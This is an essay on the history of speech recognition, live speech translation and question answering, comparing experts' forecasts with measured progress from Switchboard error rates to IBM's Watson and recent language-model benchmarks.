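Two of the statements are about machines equalling people. One says that speech recognition will be as accurate as the average human transcriber. The other says that someone could talk on the telephone with an automatic system for more than ten minutes without realizing that it isn't human. The median dates were as follows, with the share answering "never" in brackets:

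| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as a transcriber | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Ten-minute call | 2050 (30%) | 2050 (34%) | 2050 (36%) | 2035 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |

The experts' forecast date for the transcriber moved fifteen years later over the first twelve years, as one would expect if they saw no progress. Their date for the telephone call stayed at 2050 until 2015. The answer 2050 probably meant little more than "a long time from now," since it was also popular for other statements, and individual answers in 1997 ranged from 1998 to 4001.

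After that, the expected date of the telephone call moved twenty years closer in two surveys. In 1997 respondents had put it thirty years after the transcriber, which was reasonable because a machine that holds a conversation has to recognize what the caller says and also find a sensible reply. In 2021 respondents gave both the same date. Moore and Marxer suggest that large language models and convincing synthetic voices explain the latest change. The 21 respondents answered a year before ChatGPT was released, so they were early to take the models seriously.

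In their 2016 paper on the first four surveys, Moore and Marxer suggested that confidence rose between 2009 and 2015 because of Siri, the voice assistant that Apple launched in 2011, and deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, which had begun to replace parts of the older recognizers. Siri was not very accurate, but millions of people now had a speech recognizer on their phones. In a 2012 test listed in Moore's timeline, Siri correctly handled 62 percent of 1,600 requests on a loud street and 68 percent in a quieter place.

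Respondents also misjudged their own methods. In 2003 Moore asked when most recognizers would have completely abandoned n-grams, and 47 percent said never. For hidden Markov models, 41 percent said never. Frederick Jelinek, who had led IBM's speech group, had shown similar confidence in hidden Markov models in the 1990s, comparing them to the wheel, a machine perfect for its task. In 2021 nobody answered "never" for either method, and the median dates had moved earlier, to 2030 for n-grams and 2025 for hidden Markov models.

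### Kurzweil's and Gates's dates

Eight of Moore's statements date from 2003, and he took several of them from the books of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor with a commercial stake in the subject. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) recalls founding a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated word processor, and says he was dictating the rest of the book at around a hundred words a minute. He predicted that by 2009 people would dictate most text, and that translating telephones would be in common use for many language pairs.

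The workshop's respondents disagreed. In 2003 their median date for dictation was 2100, and in 2009, the year Kurzweil's forecast fell due, most said it would never happen. They were more optimistic about a telephone that let two people talk without a common language, which they expected in 2030 when surveyed in 2003 and in 2040 when surveyed in 2009.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his own forecasts and counted 115 of 147 as entirely correct. He marked the one about dictation "partially correct," citing a free dictation app that had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. But the forecast was wrong, because it said that most text would be dictated, and he conceded that it was not. Dictation can also be slow, even though people speak quickly. A 2004 study in Moore's timeline, published in a rehabilitation journal, found that a typical user might enter about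 16 words a minute by speech recognition, and that people who could type faster than 15 might gain little.

He had a better case on translating telephones. He admitted that none had been on sale in June 2009, but a Spanish-English voice translator for the iPhone came out that October, and others soon followed. His defense was that he had predicted common use, not universal use. Even so, an app two months old in one pair of languages was not in common use for many. Kurzweil's date was too early, and the workshop's dates turned out to be too late. (His bet with Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 belongs to the history of conversation programs.)

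Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted the arrival of speech recognition so often that people collected his forecasts for fun. *See BillG follow the DRY Principle* (Tilkov, 2005) repeats a summary by Matthew Thomas in which the promised year moves back and forth between 2001 and 2015. The summary gives only dates, but what Gates promised for each one also matters. *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition*, a later collection of his remarks, dates a much-copied example to October 1, 1997. In it, he says that ten years will be enough to have "perfected" speech recognition. Five days after that date, he was more careful, saying in the transcript *Remarks by Bill Gates* (Gates, 1997) that processors would have to double in power before speech was even at the edge of what they could do.

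Three other forecasts are documented well enough to check. In a passage from his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, included in Elon University's database of predictions about the internet, Gates wrote that computers could already recognize a few set commands and that deciphering an arbitrary sentence would become possible within ten years. This was roughly right, if one allows for errors and assumes a good microphone. In March 2004, according to Moore's timeline, he told a business conference that speech would be "in every device" within ten years. By 2014 this was true of most new smartphones but few other devices.

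The third was plainly wrong. In *College Tour*, a February talk at Carnegie Mellon University, Gates (2008) said Microsoft expected that in five years people would do more searches by speech than by keyboard. He also said computer scientists had been "a little optimistic" about speech and had missed the date by a couple of decades. An analyst quoted in Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech* expected speech to grow in mobile search but thought the keyboard and mouse had too many advantages for people to abandon them. She was right. In 2015, two years after Gates's deadline, the workshop's median date for speech replacing typed web search was 2061, and 44 percent said it would never happen.

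Gates was better at predicting what computers would be able to do than what people would do with them. Even speech recognition that works well can be the wrong tool for an open-plan office. The magazine *PC Advisor* gave this as one reason for putting speech recognition on its list of the 20 worst technologies in April 2007. The other reason was that a program with 99 percent accuracy still leaves a lot of errors to correct.

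### Word error rate

Researchers normally report errors rather than accuracy. To compute the word error rate, a program lines up the recognizer's output with a careful human transcript so that as few corrections as possible turn one into the other. It counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divides by the number of words N in the human transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

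Suppose that a traveler says "The flight to Boston leaves at nine fifteen tonight," and the recognizer prints "Flight to Austin leaves at nine fifty to night." It has deleted "the." It has replaced "Boston" with "Austin" and "fifteen" with "fifty." It has also turned "tonight" into "to night," which counts as one substitution and one insertion. That makes three substitutions, one deletion and one insertion in a sentence of nine words:

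WER = (3 + 1 + 1) / 9 = 0.56, or 56 percent

The traveler would care about only two of these five errors. Splitting "tonight" is harmless but counts as two errors, twice as many as the mistake that would send her to Texas. Evaluators therefore agree before scoring on rules for spellings, contractions and noises like "uh," and these rules can change a result by more than the difference between two good systems. The error rate can exceed 100 percent if a recognizer inserts enough words that nobody said.

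Still, it is a better measure than BLEU, because a recording usually has only one correct transcript and the score favors no particular method. Researchers could fairly use it to compare hidden Markov models with neural networks.

### Switchboard

The best-known series of error rates comes from Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations that Texas Instruments recorded for DARPA around 1990. In each, two Americans who didn't know each other talked for a few minutes about a topic chosen for them. Conversation like this is much harder to recognize than dictation because speakers mumble, interrupt each other and abandon sentences.

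| Year | Team | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2011 | Microsoft | 18.5% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

The teams did not all use the same test conversations, particularly in the 1990s, so the early figures are only roughly comparable with the late ones. Microsoft's 2011 system did worse than IBM's 2004 entry, which had much more training data and went over each recording several times to adapt to the speaker. Microsoft's researchers had built a fairly simple system to test whether a deep neural network made a better acoustic model, and it made a third fewer errors than a similar system without one.

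Over the whole period, the error rate halved about every seven years. IBM's halved about every six years up to 2004, but had not quite halved again eleven years later. In the middle of this period, the field could easily seem stuck. Econlib (2010) quoted the writer Robert Fortner, who said that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels." He was right that it had not reached human levels. One reason for the slowdown may be that in 2005 DARPA canceled its main program on conversational speech, halfway through its five-year term, which removed much of the incentive to compete on this test. A year after Fortner's remark, Microsoft published its result with deep networks.

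The experts surveyed became more pessimistic from 1997 to 2003, while the error rate was falling quickly. In 2015, when it had fallen to 8 percent, they still expected human accuracy to be fifteen years away. Forecasts based on the measured rate of improvement would have been more optimistic than theirs.

### The claims of human parity

In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said that speech recognition would reach parity with humans within three years, though he added that "understanding is a different story." His group announced parity that October. To get a human baseline, Microsoft had sent the test recordings to its regular professional transcription service, where one person typed each conversation and another checked it. The transcribers' error rate on the Switchboard conversations was 5.9 percent, the same as the system's.

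The test also included conversations from another collection, CallHome, in which people telephone friends and relatives. These are looser and harder to follow. The transcribers had an error rate of 11.3 percent on them, and Microsoft's system did very slightly better.

IBM disputed the human baseline. In early 2017 its researchers had several people transcribe the same recordings, had another person check the transcripts, and used the most accurate transcriber as the standard. That transcriber's error rate was 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. IBM's recognizer had reached 5.5 and 10.3 percent, so IBM concluded that machines had not yet caught up. In August Microsoft reported 5.1 percent on Switchboard and again announced parity with humans.

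Both companies measured what they said they measured, but a "human" transcriber can mean a busy professional or the best of several careful ones. The survey statement is about the average transcriber, so Microsoft's first baseline is arguably the fairer comparison. IBM's baseline is a better guide to how much of the speech can be recovered. On CallHome, IBM's transcriber made about a third fewer errors than the best machine.

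A more serious objection is that researchers had been tuning systems to Switchboard for a quarter of a century. IBM's team also noted that most of the speakers in the test set appear in the training recordings, so a recognizer could have learned their voices. The recordings are clean and have one speaker on each line, nearly always an American. Parity on Switchboard is therefore little evidence of how well a recognizer would transcribe a noisy meeting between people with Scottish accents.

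Microsoft's announcements don't seem to have persuaded the workshop's respondents. In 2021, four years after the second announcement, the median respondent still thought that recognizers would not match the average transcriber until 2030. The respondents knew what the Switchboard results meant, and evidently took the survey's statement to be about speech in general.

### Accents, noise and less-used languages

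For many speakers the gap was easy to see. Moore's timeline records that Birmingham's city council was embarrassed in 2012 when its £11 million automated telephone system turned out not to understand the local accent. In 2020, three years after the claims of parity, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford ran a more systematic test, using interviews with Black and white Americans to compare recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Every company's system did worse for the Black speakers, with an average word error rate of 35 percent, compared with 19 percent for the white speakers.

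Most of the improvement since then has come from training on more varied recordings. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. It is a single neural network that turns sound directly into text, without a hidden Markov model or a table of n-grams. Because the recordings came from so many sources, it transcribed unfamiliar accents and noisy audio more accurately than systems trained on a single clean collection.

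Noise and overlapping voices still caused errors in 2025. One of the best openly available recognizers that summer, from the chip company Nvidia, got about 1.6 percent of words wrong in clearly read audiobooks and about 10 percent in recorded meetings. The audiobook rate is hard to improve on because, at that level, mistakes in the human transcripts begin to matter. The meeting rate amounts to about fifteen mistakes per minute of discussion, assuming perhaps 150 words a minute.

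Less-used languages were further behind, mainly because so few transcribed recordings of them exist. In November 2025 Meta released a family of recognizers for more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no such system had covered before. Meta reported that in 78 percent of the languages, fewer than 10 percent of characters were wrong. This was a remarkable extension, but a character error rate near 10 percent can still leave many words wrong. If one letter in ten were wrong at random, only about 59 percent of five-letter words would be correct. Real errors cluster, so more words would usually be correct, but the transcript would still need a lot of correction.

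### Live speech translation

A translating telephone traditionally joins three programs. A recognizer turns the speech into text, a translation system translates the text, and a synthesizer reads the result aloud. Errors compound, so if the recognizer gets nine sentences in ten right and the translator gets nine in ten of those right, only about 81 percent come through both stages correctly. Translation can also be delayed, because a German speaker may leave the main verb until the end of a long sentence, and the system has to wait for it or guess. Newer systems use a single network for some or all of this work, which can preserve something of the speaker's voice.

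The first widely available speech translation for calls came in December 2014, when Microsoft opened Skype Translator to users. It was slow and made mistakes, but it let two people in different countries speak to each other without sharing a language, which is nearly word for word what the survey statement describes. Yet respondents' median date for this was 2035 in the 2015 survey and 2034 in the 2021 survey. They can't all have missed the release, since Moore and Marxer think it explains why nobody answered "never" in 2015. They must have been waiting for something that worked well, or in more languages.

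In January 2024 Samsung added translation of ordinary phone calls to its phones, initially in 13 languages. Apple added live translation through its earphones in September 2025, initially in a handful of European languages. That December Google began testing a similar service that supported more than 70 languages and worked with any headphones. By then the translating telephone was an ordinary consumer product, about fifteen years after the date Kurzweil had forecast and ten years before the workshop's date.

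Matching a human interpreter is a harder standard. In 2015 Huang predicted that machines would do it by 2020, while the workshop's median prediction was 2050. In 2021 the respondents' median prediction was 2036, and all of them thought it would happen eventually.

### Which of the statements have come true

The judgments in this table are approximate because some of Moore's statements are too vague to settle, and nobody has collected the figures for others. Each date is the median from the first survey that included the statement.

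| Statement, shortened | First median | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | True since about 2007 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | True since the late 2010s |
| Voice control is common in cars | 2007 | Probably true |
| People normally book flights by talking to an automatic telephone system | 2007 | False |
| Recognition is as accurate as the average transcriber | 2020 | True for clear speech in major languages, doubtful in noisy meetings |
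| A ten-minute call with an unnoticed machine is possible | 2050 | Probably true |
| People create most text by dictation | 2100 | False |
| Most recognizers have abandoned n-grams | 2100 | Probably true |
| Telephones translate between callers | 2030 | True for widely spoken languages |
| All mobile devices have speech recognition | 2019 | True of smartphones |
| People search on mobile phones mostly by speech | 2025 | False |

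The 1997 respondents were too optimistic about when speech recognition products would arrive, by roughly a decade for products used in the home. They were far too pessimistic about when a machine could hold a telephone conversation. In May 2018 Google demonstrated a system that held short conversations, and people immediately worried that it would deceive those who answered. The main remaining difficulty was generating enough to say for a ten-minute call, and language models have since removed most of it.

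The experts seem to have missed the arrival of dictation on new PCs. Microsoft included speech recognition in Windows Vista, which went on sale in January 2007 and soon came with most new computers. Yet in 2009 the workshop's median date for dictation on most new PCs was 2015. Perhaps the respondents didn't count a feature that hardly anyone used. When a Microsoft manager demonstrated it to financial analysts in 2006, he dictated "Dear Mom" and the computer typed "Dear Aunt," followed by nonsense that grew as he tried to delete it.

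The false forecasts are mostly about people's habits. The median forecast for when booking flights by voice would become the norm slipped from 2007 to 2032 over the first four surveys, and by 2015, 41 percent of respondents said it never would. Their reason was that booking on the web was easier, not that recognizers were getting worse.

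## Question answering and IBM's Watson

Researchers usually studied question answering separately from speech recognition, starting from typed questions. LUNAR and the database interfaces of the 1970s and 1980s each took their answers from a database built for one subject. In the 1990s researchers turned to open-domain question answering, in which a question can be about almost anything and the program looks for the answer in ordinary documents.

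### The TREC evaluations

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of shared evaluations organized by NIST, had been testing document search since 1992. In 1999 it added a question-answering track, which NIST's *Overview* describes as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that were not restricted to one subject. Each system received about 200 factual questions and a large collection of news articles, and could offer five ranked answers to each question. The best systems found a correct answer for more than two thirds of the questions. When answers could be up to 250 characters long, a program could do well by finding the passage that shared the most words with the question. A limit of 50 characters required more analysis.

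The organizers then made the task harder nearly every year. By 2007 a system had to give a single answer to each factual question, with nothing extra in it, and name a document that supported it. The questions came in series about one subject, such as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball ("What year did Curveball defect?"). The documents now included blogs, and if documents contradicted each other, the system had to choose the more credible answer. The collection contained no answer to 16 of the 360 questions, and systems were supposed to report that.

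*Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Kelly and Lin, 2007) reports that the best system, from the Texas company Lymba, answered 70.6 percent of the factual questions correctly. The next best got 49.4 percent, the third 28.9 percent and the tenth 20.6 percent. Neither of the top two correctly identified any unanswerable questions.

The top TREC scores, two thirds in 1999 and 71 percent in 2007, understate the progress over those eight years, because the later systems had one guess instead of five and faced harder questions. TREC scores are therefore a poor way to compare one year with another, though they work well for comparing systems in the same year. The 2007 results do show that a typical research system still got about four questions in five wrong.

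### IBM's first attempt at Jeopardy!

IBM's PIQUANT, which four people had worked on for six years, was one of the stronger TREC systems and answered about a third of the questions correctly. The company wanted a public challenge to follow Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chose *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz.

In *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue worded as a statement, and the contestant replies with a question. If the clue describes a drug that relieves the symptoms of ADD and has few side effects, the correct response is "What is Ritalin?" When the host finishes reading, a light comes on, and the first of three contestants to press a button may answer. Anyone who presses too early must wait half a second before trying again. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. On a few clues,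 called Daily Doubles, one contestant bets and answers alone, and at the end all three bet on a final clue. Many clues depend on wordplay. In the category "Rhyme Time," the clue "It's where Pele stores his ball" calls for "soccer locker."

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that IBM spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to *Jeopardy!* and then tried it on 500 old clues. It got 13 percent right overall, and 47 percent right on the 5 percent of clues where its confidence was highest. The texts it searched contained the answers to more than 90 percent of the clues, so missing information was not the main problem. OpenEphyra, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, had answered 45 percent of the questions from one year of TREC but got less than 15 percent of the clues right. IBM thought a machine would have to attempt about 70 percent of the clues, get more than 80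 percent of those right, and take no more than three seconds over each.

### How DeepQA answered a clue

The team spent months adding published methods to the old system, with little effect, and in late 2007 adopted a new design called DeepQA, which the Watson machine used to play the game. DeepQA ran more than 100 techniques side by side, many of them well known, and a model trained on old clues determined how much each one counted. Watson played without an internet connection, searching a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and related passages the team had gathered from the web.

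One of the team's published examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The program first parsed the clue and looked for its focus, the part that the answer could replace to make a complete statement. Here the focus is "He." The program also looked for a word that gave the type of answer. "He" indicates little more than a man, while "this maneuver" in a chess clue is more specific. IBM found 2,500 different types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample, so writing special rules for each of those 200 would still have missed most of the clues. If a clue contained several facts, the program could also split it and work on the parts separately.

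Next, several search engines looked for text related to the clue, and the program extracted possible answers, such as article titles and names in passages, from the results. This produced several hundred candidates, including Nixon in this case. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. If it was missing, the later stages could not recover it. Quick tests, such as whether a candidate was the right type of thing, then cut the list to about 100.

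For each remaining candidate, the program searched again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue. One passage it found for Nixon was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs rated evidence of this kind. One counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, giving rare words more weight. Another measured the longest sequences they had in common. Neither could distinguish Nixon from Ford, because the passage contains both names. A third scorer compared the grammatical structure of the clue and the passage. The answer had to be the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that is Nixon, so Nixon scored higher than Ford.

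Other scorers checked dates and places. For the clue "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in ..." the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the program ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817. When a clue asked which country has the longest land border with Chile, simple search favored Bolivia because its border dispute with Chile was often in the news. The geographical evidence helped put Argentina ahead.

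The program then merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe," and combined their scores. The trained model converted each candidate's scores into a confidence, the estimated probability that the candidate was correct.

Watson tried to answer only if its confidence in the top candidate was above a threshold. On a clue worth D dollars, a player who is right with probability c gains on average

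cD − (1 − c)D = (2c − 1)D

which is positive whenever c is more than one half. The best threshold can be very different near the end of a game. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, who designed this part of the system, give the case of a player with just under half the leader's score on the last clue, who may have to try to answer however unsure they are, because otherwise the leader is certain to win.

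### Precision and the share of clues answered

IBM's team plotted precision, the percentage of attempted clues that a system gets right, against the share answered, the percentage of all clues that it attempts. Precision alone was not enough because a player can raise it by skipping difficult clues. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers the share answered and should raise precision, so each system produces a curve.

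Suppose two systems would each get 40 clues right out of 100 if they had to answer them all. If one has perfect confidence estimates and attempts only the 50 clues it is most confident about, those will include all 40 it would get right, for a precision of 80 percent. If the other's confidence estimates are meaningless, it will get about 20 of its 50 right, and its precision will stay at about 40 percent wherever it sets its confidence threshold.

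Ferrucci and colleagues report this progress:

| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | PIQUANT | 47% precision on 5% of clues, 13% on all of them |
| End of 2008 | DeepQA | About 70% precision on 70% of clues |
| 2010 | DeepQA | About 85% precision on 70% of clues |

In 2008 the program took two hours to answer each clue on a single processor. By 2010 the team had spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores, and each clue usually took less than five seconds.

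For a human baseline, IBM plotted the winners of nearly 2,000 past games on the same chart. They typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues, with 85 to 95 percent precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62 percent of the clues with 92 percent precision. By this measure, Watson was performing at the level of past winners in 2010.

The chart makes Watson look better against people than it was, however, because a person's share included only the clues on which they had beaten two opponents to the button, while Watson's curve assumed no opponents. Tesauro and colleagues later estimated that the ten best players in their data tried to answer 85.5 percent of clues. Their precision was 91.5 percent, so they could answer about 78 percent of all clues correctly. The same calculation gives about 53 percent for average contestants and 60 percent for Watson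 in 2010. Watson could have answered some more clues correctly by lowering its threshold, but it was still well behind the best players.

In practice games between October 2009 and March 2010, Watson won 47 of 73 against former Jeopardy! contestants, most of whom had been on the show once or twice. In the fall of 2010, an improved version won 39 of 55 against finalists and semifinalists from the show's annual Tournament of Champions.

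### The match and the "Toronto" error

On January 14, 2011, Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, probably the two best contestants in the show's history, at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York. The match aired a month later. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, wrote that the match followed almost four years of work. Watson received each clue as text. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or that the host has to explain.

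| | First game | Second game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | $35,734 | $41,413 | $77,147 |
| Ken Jennings | $4,800 | $19,200 | $24,000 |
| Brad Rutter | $10,400 | $11,200 | $21,600 |

Watson's best-known mistake came on the final clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities." The clue, which did not contain the word "city," described a place whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both correctly wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, and the audience gasped.

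A reader commenting on an article in The New Atlantis (2011) passed on IBM's explanation that a *Jeopardy!* category often doesn't give the type of the answer, so Watson treated "U.S. Cities" as a hint rather than a requirement. IBM said that Watson got the clue right when the clue itself included "this US city". The magazine's writer replied, correctly, that this category plainly did restrict the answer. But Watson's confidence in its answer, Toronto, was only 14 percent, with Chicago second at 11 percent, and it had bet only $947. It would not have answered an ordinary clue with so little confidence, but every player has to answer the final one.

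The broadcast showed viewers Watson's top three answers and its confidence in each. Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, enjoyed this display because it revealed the range of possibilities the program was evaluating, but it also gave critics plenty to criticize.

### Whether the buzzer decided it

According to Information Today, Jennings explained his loss by saying that games between people are "more often won by the fastest thumb than the fastest brain," and that an electronic thumb magnifies the advantage. Watson waited for the signal that the buttons were active and, if its confidence in an answer was high enough, could press within about ten milliseconds. People cannot react that fast, so the human players had to anticipate the light and risk pressing too early.

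Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players of the highest class all tried to answer, Watson buzzed in first about 70 percent of the time. If all three had been equally fast, it would have been first a third of the time. The figures above allow a rough estimate of the effect across all clues. If Watson attempted 70 percent of the clues and each champion independently attempted 85.5 percent, Watson would be first to answer on about half of them. With equal speed, Watson would be first on about 27 percent and each champion on about 36 percent. Watson had improved since attempting 70 percent of clues, but even if it had become as good as its opponents, equal speed would have given it only a third of the clues.

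Watson also had better betting strategies than people do. In simulations, it won 70 percent of its games with its full set of strategies for betting, choosing clues and buzzing, and 50 percent with simple rules of thumb. Its advantages in betting and buzzing have little to do with language, and together they probably turned a close contest into a rout. The computer scientist Aaronson seems to have been right that without buzzers Watson would still have done amazingly well, but the match would have been much closer.

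Watson needed accurate answers as well as a fast buzzer to compete at all. PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system, was right less than half the time even on the 5 percent of clues where its confidence was highest, so buzzing in quickly would have lost it money. Two games are too few to rank three players, as IBM's team had pointed out before the match. The practice games and the tests on thousands of unseen clues are better evidence of what Watson could do.

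### A landmark, or a search engine with additions

Computer scientists told Scientific American that Watson was an important advance that would lead to much better search engines. A speaker's biography of Ferrucci, the project's leader, published by the University of Manchester, went further and said that people had thought the task "insurmountable" with existing technology. Such a biography is not the best source, and it is hard to know how widely people had believed this. Patrick Winston of MIT told Scientific American that he planned to go to bed early and watch the reruns. He was not interested because Watson made no attempt at common sense or imagination.

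The New Atlantis called Watson "essentially search engine technology" with some basic language processing on top. It relied partly on an experiment that Stephen Wolfram, who was promoting his own question-answering service, had published just before the broadcast in *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha* (2011). Wolfram had his staff feed a sample of old clues into ordinary search engines. The right answer was somewhere on Google's first page of results for 69 percent of the clues, according to destinyland's summary, *Google Would Beat Bing At Jeopardy, Says Wolfram*.

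This figure is not directly comparable to Jennings's 79 percent in the same summary, because a page of results contains dozens of names and a contestant has to choose one. When Wolfram's staff took the title of the first result as the answer, they were right about 20 percent of the time. SmartData Collective reports that IBM ran a similar experiment and found answers for only 20 to 25 percent of the clues, perhaps because it counted more strictly. Most of the difference between 20 percent and Watson's results came from analyzing the clue and weighing the evidence, which is language processing by any ordinary definition. Looking up answers in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

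The New Atlantis made a stronger case with its list of errors. Asked for the "anatomical oddity" of a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904, Watson answered "leg," when the oddity was that he was missing one. In a category about computer keys, its top candidate for the place "where the heart is" was "Home Is Where the Heart Is." For a period of art, it answered "Picasso." In each case Watson gave the wrong kind of answer, a mistake an educated adult would hardly ever make. These examples don't show how often Watson failed, because the writer chose them from a match in which it was usually right. It was also unfair to include Watson's repetition of Jennings's wrong answer, "the 1920s," because Watson had no access to what Jennings had said.

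In a reply to his readers, the writer granted that Watson was "quite an accomplishment" but maintained that IBM had applied existing methods to a new task. IBM came close to agreeing in its own paper, where it wrote that combining the techniques mattered far more than any one of them. An experiment on TREC questions supports a similar view. DeepQA answered 51 percent of them correctly without adaptation in 2010 and 67 percent with it, much better than PIQUANT had done, so the design was useful outside a quiz. But Lymba had already scored 70.6 percent on the 2007 questions, and although the two sets may have differed in difficulty, this suggests that IBM was not far ahead of everyone else at finding facts. Its clearer achievements were Watson's speed, reliable confidence estimates and ability to cope with oddly worded clues.

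The philosopher John Searle made a more radical objection in the *Wall Street Journal*, under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" It rests on a thought experiment he first published in 1980, which Warthen quotes in *Just FYI*. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English instruction book for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the book to pass out correct answers, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer has nothing he lacks in the room, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. The usual reply is that the whole system of man, book and boxes understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the book and still not understand Chinese.

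Searle's argument that Watson lacked understanding doesn't help measure how quickly the field was progressing, whether or not he is right, because it would apply equally to a program that never made a mistake. The "leg" and "Picasso" errors are more useful evidence, because a better program could avoid them.

IBM's researchers had mostly not claimed that Watson understood anything. In Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy*, Ferrucci said his goal was "to simply solve a task," and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that even a scaled-up Watson would not have humanlike intelligence. Big Think's *Watson Really a Fool* harshly criticized the machine but said that its builders were careful and that other people were responsible for the hype.

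### Watson in medicine

IBM planned from the start to use Watson in medicine. The slides for Ferrucci's talk *Building Watson* (2010) listed health care among the uses that would make the project relevant to IBM's customers. After the match, Jennings wrote that IBM foresaw automation in fields like medical diagnosis, according to Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson makes it official*. In September 2011 the insurer WellPoint contracted to use Watson to scan guidelines and medical records and help doctors make diagnoses and choose treatments.

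In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a system to advise cancer doctors, starting with leukemia. An audit by the University of Texas System, published in early 2017, found that the center had spent more than $62 million on the project without using the system to treat patients. The center had meanwhile switched to electronic records software that was incompatible with the system. The auditors criticized how the center had awarded and managed the contracts, but said they were not judging the technology.

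IBM developed another product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents in which specialists complained of "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. According to the documents, the cause was that Watson had been trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. Studies mostly measured whether it agreed with local doctors, which doesn't show whether patients did better. It agreed with doctors in 93 percent of breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bangalore, but in only about half of colon cancer cases at one in South Korea.

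IBM spent about $4 billion buying companies for its health business. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the business, including the data and analytics products, to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

IBM's marketing deserves most of the blame for the disappointment over Watson in cancer care. *Jeopardy!* clues have short answers that someone has already written down, and IBM had tens of thousands of old clues with known answers for training. A cancer patient's record is long and incomplete, specialists disagree about the best treatment, and it can take years to find out whether a choice was right. The quiz results gave no reason to expect the method to work without a large set of questions with known answers. "Watson" had also become a brand covering many products, some of which had little in common with the *Jeopardy!* system.

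The research itself also deserves some criticism. The 2010 paper described DeepQA as an "extensible architecture" and named medicine as a field the team was exploring, but its evidence of extensibility was one successful adaptation to another set of short factual questions. A different Watson product did better on a task closer to DeepQA's original one. In a 2017 study of about 1,000 cancer patients at the University of North Carolina, it searched the literature on genetic mutations and found possible treatments or trials that a panel of experts had missed for about a third of the patients.

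### Question answering in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have since replaced nearly all of DeepQA's separate parts. A single network reads the question and writes the answer, either from what it absorbed in training or after searching the web and reading the results. By 2023, Google's PaLM 2 could answer about 86 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a large collection from quiz websites, without looking anything up. Trivia of the ordinary kind was close to saturation. (Tests in which the system gets a passage and answers questions about it have a history of their own.)

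OpenAI therefore released a harder set, SimpleQA, in October 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, chosen because OpenAI's models often got them wrong. GPT-4o, one of the company's main models at the time, answered 38 percent correctly from memory. With web search, a version of the same model reached 90 percent in March 2025.

Models that answer from memory were often worse than Watson at withholding answers that were likely to be wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, attempted 99 percent of the questions and got 24 percent of the total right, so its precision was also about 24 percent. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, attempted only 48 percent and got 22 percent of the total right, for a precision of about 46 percent. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model first, although it gave nearly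 three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's researchers argued that such rankings encourage models to guess. *Jeopardy!* discouraged guessing by subtracting money for wrong answers.

Search did not make the answers reliable in everyday use. In mid-2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to news questions from the free versions of four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, and 20 percent of the answers had major factual errors or outdated information.

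The systems improved very quickly, though, on questions that require a long search. OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find. A question might ask for a research paper and give only hints about where its authors had studied. People given two hours per question and no help from AI solved about 29 percent. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that reads web pages for many minutes before answering, solved about half, and in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 percent.

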